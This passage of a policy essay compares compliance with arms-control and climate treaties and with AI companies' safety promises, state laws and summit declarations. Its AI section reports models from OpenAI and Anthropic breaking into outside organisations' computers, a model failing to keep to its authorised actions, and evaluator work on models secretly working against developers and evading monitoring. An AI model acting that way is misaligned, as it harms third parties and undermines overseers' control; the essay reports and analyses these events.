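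The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled part of the argument by banning riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". It does not define that phrase, and according to Arms Control Law, its exception for law enforcement is also unclear. When the US Senate approved the convention, it forbade the president to alter Ford's order. An American government can therefore still defend the uses that the order permits by arguing that they are not methods of warfare.

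### Novichok and the general definition

Canfil contrasts the short protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is roughly 400 times as long and lists chemicals by their structure. The list did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. In Canfil's view, the other members could not find Russia in breach because novichok was not on the list.

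He makes a serious factual error when he writes that the Skripals and four other people died. Both Skripals survived, as did a police officer who fell ill. Only Dawn Sturgess died. That summer her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle he had found, and she sprayed herself with the poison inside.

A larger problem with the legal argument is that a toxic chemical need not be on any list to count as a chemical weapon under the convention. The definition covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living processes, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and held in suitable types and quantities. The lists determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. On this reading, using novichok to poison someone was already a breach in 2018. Britain, France, Germany and the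 United States took that position in a joint statement eleven days after the attack.

Syria is another test, because chlorine is not on the lists either. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on a town in 2018. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. This would have been difficult if the convention banned only the chemicals it lists.

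A dispute about facts delayed action over Salisbury. Russia denied responsibility, and the OPCW confirmed what the poison was but had no authority to name the attacker. In June 2018 its members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and, on request, help other members investigate attacks on their territory. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack on Skripal.

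The convention's members added novichok agents to its lists after long negotiations with Russia over which chemical structures to include. The change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still unlisted. Canfil is therefore right that lists fall behind inventors. But the convention also contains a general ban, so it is not an example of a treaty made only of specific rules. If anything, its history supports his theory in a different way, since its general definition covered novichok agents that the lists omitted.

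The general ban made the breach easy for other governments to recognise, and more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. These penalties were evidently too small to matter once Russia was at war. Ukraine has accused Russian forces of using riot-control agents to drive soldiers out of trenches. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding one such agent, CS, in samples from the front, but did not say who had used it. If Ukraine is right, Russia is breaking a ban that clearly covers such cases.

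### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 leaves little room for differing interpretations. Its members may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or approaches them. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) notes that the convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Several of the states with the largest armies never joined, including the United States, China and India, according to the American Society of International Law. Russia and Pakistan are not members either.

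Lithuania ratified the convention in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, around the time that all three entered NATO. Finland and Poland followed in 2012. Finland had to destroy about a million stored mines. But an invasion seemed unlikely, so mines seemed dispensable.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that judgement. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence called the recommendation a strategic message that these countries would use every option to defend themselves. Finland soon made the same decision.

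All five gave formal notice between June and August 2025. The Baltic states' exits took effect on 27 December, and MAG, a charity that clears mines, gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before they left.

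As it left the convention, Lithuania planned to order tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines. LRT (2025), the Lithuanian public broadcaster, reported that Lithuania and Finland expected to start producing them in 2026, for themselves and for Ukraine. The convention therefore had depth for these states by 2025, because it prevented them from acquiring weapons they wanted.

The Mine Ban Treaty's precise wording made it hard for the five European states that withdrew to stay and claim that their new mines were lawful. As Fearon's model would suggest, they had to cheat, leave or persuade the other members to change the terms. Leaving openly helped other governments prepare, but it did not help civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk.

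Ukraine was also a member but could not withdraw, because the convention does not allow a state to leave while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. The other members rejected this at their annual meeting in Geneva in December, saying that the convention has no provision for suspension. They quickly settled how the convention should be read but had no way to enforce that reading. A government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to give up mines because other members object.

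The members responded mildly to the five withdrawals. Their final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak. Some delegations sympathised with the security concerns of the states that left, which suggests that leaving did limited damage to those states' reputations.

The convention also seems to have influenced the United States, the most important democracy outside it. Abramson reports that before 2024 the United States had not exported banned mines, had stopped producing new ones, and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. This resembles compliance with a treaty the United States never joined, though a military with precision weapons may simply have had little use for such mines. The restraint depended on each president's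 policy. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world.

By insisting on a complete ban, the Ottawa negotiators gave up major military powers as members, which a looser agreement on the same weapon has attracted. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons permits anti-personnel mines under restrictions and requires "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel belong to it. So do the five states that left the Ottawa Convention, none of which had to leave the protocol to lay mines. However, the protocol has not kept Russia from mining large parts of Ukraine.

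### Paris after the American exits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each party write its own pledge, so the most important numbers are not in the treaty. Its drafters also had to settle how much more to ask of rich countries. The 1992 climate convention had referred to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developing countries, notably India and China, stressed responsibility for past emissions, which fell mostly on the West. The United States stressed capabilities, which change as countries grow richer, so China's duties would grow with its economy.

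The negotiators in Paris kept the old phrase and added "in the light of different national circumstances", words that the United States and China had agreed on a year earlier, which left both readings possible. Lawyers had often used such solutions before. Columbia Law School describes a working paper by Susan Biniaz, for many years the lead American climate lawyer, whose title refers to punctuation "and 30 other ways" climate negotiators had resolved their disputes.

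The negotiators could not leave every word vague. On the last day of the Paris climate talks, the final draft said that developed countries "shall" lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The American delegation objected because a binding duty might have required the Senate's approval. The organisers changed the word to "should", making the duty optional so that the United States could join, and called the change a technical correction.

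The United States has not stayed in the agreement continuously. President Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave, but no party could give notice during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect only a year after notice. The United States left on 4 November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden the following February. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country left for a second time a year later.

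In simple versions of Barrett's coalition model, the loss of a large member can make the others stop contributing. No other country has left the Paris Agreement after either American exit. In late 2020, as the first exit took effect, the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to a 55 percent cut, measured against 1990. China had promised that September to reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Both decisions came close to the American presidential election, which Biden had been likely to win, so they may have reflected an expectation that the United States would soon rejoin.

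Staying in the agreement was also easy, because a government that wanted to do less could adjust its pledge. Brazil did this in December 2020. It kept its target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, but revised its estimate of the 2005 level from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This raised the emissions allowed in 2030 from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil restored the lower limit in 2023, under a new president. It remained a party in good standing throughout. A committee oversees compliance with the agreement, but its rules forbid it to punish anyone.

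The second American exit coincided with a slow round of new pledges, which were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only 60 parties, responsible for 63 percent of global emissions, had submitted or announced one. China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The European Union missed several deadlines while its members argued over their target. Most governments had also been late in the previous round, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the United States.

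The UN Environment Programme reported in November 2025 that global greenhouse gas emissions had reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024. It expected warming of 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fulfilled their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasts were 3 to 3.5°C. Some of the improvement since the previous year's report came from changes in method, and the American withdrawal from the agreement was about to cancel another part of it.

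The agreement may have contributed to the longer-term improvement, but so did a fall of about 90 percent in the price of solar power between 2010 and the early 2020s. A country's membership can have little to do with its emissions. In 2020, the year the United States first left, American emissions were about a fifth below their 2005 level, mainly because gas and renewables had replaced coal and the pandemic had kept people at home.

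No institution with power over the parties has settled what "differentiated" requires. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) explains that the 2025 climate opinion acknowledged both past emissions and present capabilities. Rajamani's *Untangling the Gordian knot* concludes that the opinion resolved some of the disputes over differentiation. In practice, each government still decides what the term requires of it when it writes its pledge.

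### What four cases cannot prove

Five states have left the precise Ottawa Convention and only one has left the vaguer Paris Agreement, but this does not show that vague agreements bind better. The five left because the convention prohibited something they wanted to do, while Brazil could loosen its climate target without leaving the Paris Agreement. The risks of complying also grew in very different ways, since Finland feared an invasion and Trimble feared losing an election. These risks cannot be measured on a common scale, so the cases cannot show how much added risk an agreement with a given wording can withstand.

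The four agreements differed in more than their wording. The Ottawa Convention deals with a weapon that a threatened state may want urgently, and the Paris Agreement with damage that builds up over decades. In Northern Ireland, the DUP stayed outside the agreement and wanted to replace its supporters, whereas the United States in 1969 hoped to join the chemical weapons agreement. With so few cases, any of these differences could explain the outcomes as well as the wording does.

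Single cases are better at disproving claims that something always or never happens. The Geneva Protocol shows that a general rule can influence a state that has not ratified it, and the Ottawa Convention shows that clear terms do not guarantee that members will stay. Comparisons within one agreement are more informative than comparisons between agreements, so the different outcomes of prisoner release and disarmament in Northern Ireland deserve more weight than any contrast between the Belfast and Paris agreements.

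All five texts are also still in force and famous enough for historians to have studied them closely, so the selection leaves out vague agreements that collapsed. One of these was the second Minsk agreement, which Ukraine, Russia and Russian-backed separatists signed in February 2015 to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine wanted security and control of its border before it granted the separatist regions autonomy, while Russia wanted elections and autonomy first. Russia also maintained that it was a mediator with no duties of its own. Despite French and German mediation, the parties argued over the order for seven years. In February 2022 President Putin declared that the agreement no longer existed and invaded Ukraine. Northern Ireland's agreement survived a similar dispute over sequence, but two cases cannot show which outcome is more common.

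## Safety promises made by AI companies

AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023, so these promises have a much shorter record than the Belfast or Ottawa agreements. But the cost of restraint has risen unusually fast, because the leading companies now earn billions of dollars a year from models that a rival can overtake within months. Some important developers have never signed a promise alongside them.

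### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on significant new models.

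The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each new release. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was stronger than anything available in July 2023, so the promise to publish a report covered it if "current" meant that date. If "current" meant the day of release, the promise did not cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had already released stronger models. This second reading would also exempt any company that always stayed slightly behind the leader.

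In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated". Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, much as each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own climate pledge.

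The deadline was the clearest part of the Seoul promises, so it was easy to see that Elon Musk's company xAI was late. It published only a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and took until August. Disputes about content were harder to settle. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called it experimental, and published the model's safety report some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

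A precise promise is of little use if only the company can check whether it was kept. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a research team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because these people talked to a reporter.

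### What the compliance scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, is the most detailed audit of the 2023 list. They scored all sixteen companies with a rubric based on the eight commitments, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, which means the other five averaged about 54 percent.

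Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. It may stay silent for a good reason, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. It could still let an outsider inspect them and publish the verdict, and Wang and colleagues recommend disclosures that others can verify. A company with a large communications staff may also score too high, because its blog posts can make its practices look better than they are.

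Vague promises are also hard to score. The companies promised to "prioritize" research on the risks AI poses to society without saying how much research that would take, so a scorer has to choose a standard they never agreed to. The audit also cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 and published a report on its risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such things, so its high score partly reflects what it was already doing.

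*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of the frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, or a level of capability at which it would pause development.

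The scoring criteria go beyond the Seoul text, so these low scores do not mean that the companies broke two-thirds of their Seoul promises. The scores also reflect only the quality of a document, which a company could write well and then ignore. But the missing thresholds matter even on a generous reading, because thresholds were the central promise at Seoul, and it is hard to see when a company has crossed one that has no number or test.

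### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had gone further than the joint lists in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. The company promised to pause if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready. An exception added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

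On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals in place of fixed triggers.

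Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests under the policy had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company had ended up arguing over uncertain results. Governments had not passed the rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as defending model weights against the best-funded foreign intelligence agencies, were probably more than any one company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

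Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in the same article that the change showed safety methods falling behind the technology. He supported more open reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is strongest if the alternative to Anthropic is a less careful company that would build the same model a few months later, but every company in a close race can make the same argument. The old promise did not depend on what other companies did, so a government or rival considering restraint could count on at least one company stopping. Under the new policy, two evenly matched companies can each conclude that they have no significant lead, so neither stops.

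Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

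The argument for such clauses is that one more unsafe model adds little risk once the first is available. This is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model gains little from a second. It is much less convincing for accidents, because each company can separately lose control of its own models.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of a serious loss of control. The chance of at least one such event in a year is 9.6 percent. If one company relaxes its safeguards and its own risk doubles, that chance rises to 11.5 percent. If a second company does the same, it rises to 13.3 percent, so the second decision adds almost as much risk as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if applied honestly, would rule out relaxing safeguards in a case like this.

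A reciprocity clause could also discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since the rival would soon lose any lead it gained. But that works only if the rival cares more about its lead than about the added danger, and much of the danger falls on people outside both companies. If every developer may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, a company that never promised anything can set the standard for all.

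### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped while their rivals kept going, contrary to what this evidence would suggest. They did so after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

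| Made public in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met them |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Trial-and-error training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
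| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

These dates come from news agencies and the companies' own posts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the last decision was made because GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

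The pauses were costly by industry standards. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI put off a flagship release while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would also delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". So competition does not always prevent restraint.

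It is less clear that written promises caused the pauses. The strongest evidence that they did is OpenAI's first pause. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model at the highest risk level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Anthropic, however, paused some of its training six months after giving up its promise to pause. Both companies also had other reasons to stop, since they faced angry victims, investigators and worried customers.

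The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually easy to recognise. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In the compliance condition from the earlier models, the chance that others would recognise the failure was therefore close to one. Less visible warnings seem to have had less effect. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its AI models began hacking outside systems.

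On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could show outsiders less obvious failures if the company lets them publish their findings. Coordinating the pace is harder because rivals must agree.

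### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by a statute and fines.

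The signatories first state that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. They then set out four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal quotes at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways" | How strong "robust" controls must be |
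| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team must be, and how fast the fixes |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see and who reads the results |
| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes problems | What it must do about a serious finding |

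The wording is unclear in all three ways. "Robust" is vague. "Auditor or evaluator" is general, since it covers anyone from an accounting firm to a research charity. "Unintended" is ambiguous, because it could mean unintended by the developer or unwelcome to the system's owner. If a customer deliberately used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hack would be intended by the customer but unauthorised by the hospital. The phrase fits deliberate misuse less well than it fits the summer's incidents, in which the companies had not meant their models to attack anybody.

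National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. The document also does not require the companies to publish their audits. Trump called it "morally binding".

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official on the US committee that reviews foreign investments doubts that the companies have made a promise, because they only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody could prove such a statement false. The companies use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly and set standards. This criticism is mostly fair, but it leaves out the Accord's last sentence, where the signatories say they are "committed to doing this"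 whether or not the law requires it. A company that did nothing would have trouble explaining that sentence, although the Accord sets no deadline.

Even the signatories described the Accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Amodei could sign it as a step towards regulation while the administration presented it as a reason not to regulate.

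### Who signed and who did not

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

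| Company | White House list, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral (France), Zhipu (China) | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No |

Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed, build their own models and also rent computing power to other developers. Their absence probably does not tempt the signatories much to break their promises, because a company can hire an auditor and form a board committee without falling behind its competitors. The temptation would grow if an auditor advised holding back a model that a rival was about to match. American officials mention Chinese developers more than any other outsiders, and Trump has argued against slowing down, saying that the United States cannot let China take the lead.

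The Accord's depth also differs between signatories. Seventeen days before they signed, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let in outside evaluators, so the third layer added little to what they had already offered. It may require more of the other four.

### Auditors and dates

In November 2026 OpenAI named the first outside groups that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord.

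Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its finished models. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. The evaluators can get access to source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

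OpenAI took real steps within about two months of Altman's promise. But as ITPro describes them, all four projects concern how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them, and none covers biological or chemical threats, which the Accord also names. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase, and the reports are still to come.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and outside review of their work.

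Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. A similar commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), acknowledges this interest, saying that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The argument can still be right, and the National Law Review makes much the same point about evaluators whom the audited company chooses and pays. But accreditation could exclude small research groups that understand the models better than an accounting firm does, and Schellman's commercial interest is a reason for caution about that part of the proposal.

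The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, quotes the White House as saying each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carries a longer quotation, in which the companies agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on their models by the same date. They also committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

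In early December 2026, none of these promises had fallen due. They improve on the September text because anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by 31 December, but their content is still loose. The companies need only produce a timetable for the technical controls by that date, and the controls can come later. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may hire one before either of them knows what the auditor should measure. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each.

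### State laws that hold a company to its own policy

Some American states can enforce promises like these without writing technical rules. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment.

Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. The company chooses its own answers, but once it has published the framework, it is legally bound to follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements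 about catastrophic risk, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns.

Unlike deception law, SB 53 requires a regulator to show only that the company did not follow its framework. It also makes breaches more likely to be noticed, because employees can report them with less fear of losing their jobs.

A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under this rule. Anthropic had in any case published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so a company's best-known safety policy may not be the one that binds it.

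In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. If courts accept such explanations, SB 53 will reward vague drafting. If they instead interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them, companies will have a reason to write more precisely or promise less.

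The $1 million penalty is also small. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, so it took in that much in less than half an hour. A lawsuit can hurt a company more through disclosure and bad publicity than through the fine. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

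The federal government may remove these laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 seeks a single national standard that would override conflicting state rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends the order as protection from the cost of complying with varying state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts.

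Companies have an interest in what would replace the state laws. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists the voluntary White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national system. If Congress turned the Accord's four layers into law, defined who counts as independent and set penalties, the national rule could be stronger than SB 53 and would also cover companies that never signed. If Congress copied the Accord's wording and overrode the states, companies would be legally required to maintain "robust" controls but no longer to follow their published policies.

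## Agreements between states on AI safety

Neither the United States nor China can use its own laws to stop a company in the other country from training a dangerous model there, so limits that cover both need an agreement between governments. Since 2023 governments have issued four summit declarations on AI, and in 2026 the United States and China opened a dialogue about its risks. None of these legally obliges anyone to hold back a model. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, but governments have not adopted any of them.

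### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of it. On policy, they agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ, which is compatible with almost any national policy.

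Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, went further in Seoul in May 2024. They signed a statement naming AI abilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or evading human oversight. They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. France had widened the subject to include jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement contained no thresholds of the kind the ministers in Seoul had discussed.

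The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement was too vague, lacking "practical clarity" about global governance, and did not deal properly with national security. Some observers suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

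Both countries signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China and more than eighty other participants. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently didn't consider the declaration a form of global governance.

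| Summit | Countries that signed | Important absentee | Most specific language on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | None of those attending | Catastrophic harm is possible |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | China | Named dangerous abilities, planned thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | United States, Britain | General aims for safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 | None of the leading AI powers | General aims and voluntary initiatives |

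China did not sign the most specific text, and the text with the most signatories commits them to the least, as the models of consensus would predict. The Paris text does not fit that pattern, because it was weaker on safety but still lost two of the countries that had led the earlier work. Donald Trump had also returned to office three weeks before the summit, and each host chose its own agenda and guest list. The later texts are also weaker on safety largely because they concern other subjects, whereas the negotiators of Resolution 242 loosened a single disputed clause. Four declarations are too few to separate these explanations.

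The summits produced some shared work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that experts from 33 countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and that several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. But Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, so they might well have founded them without a declaration.

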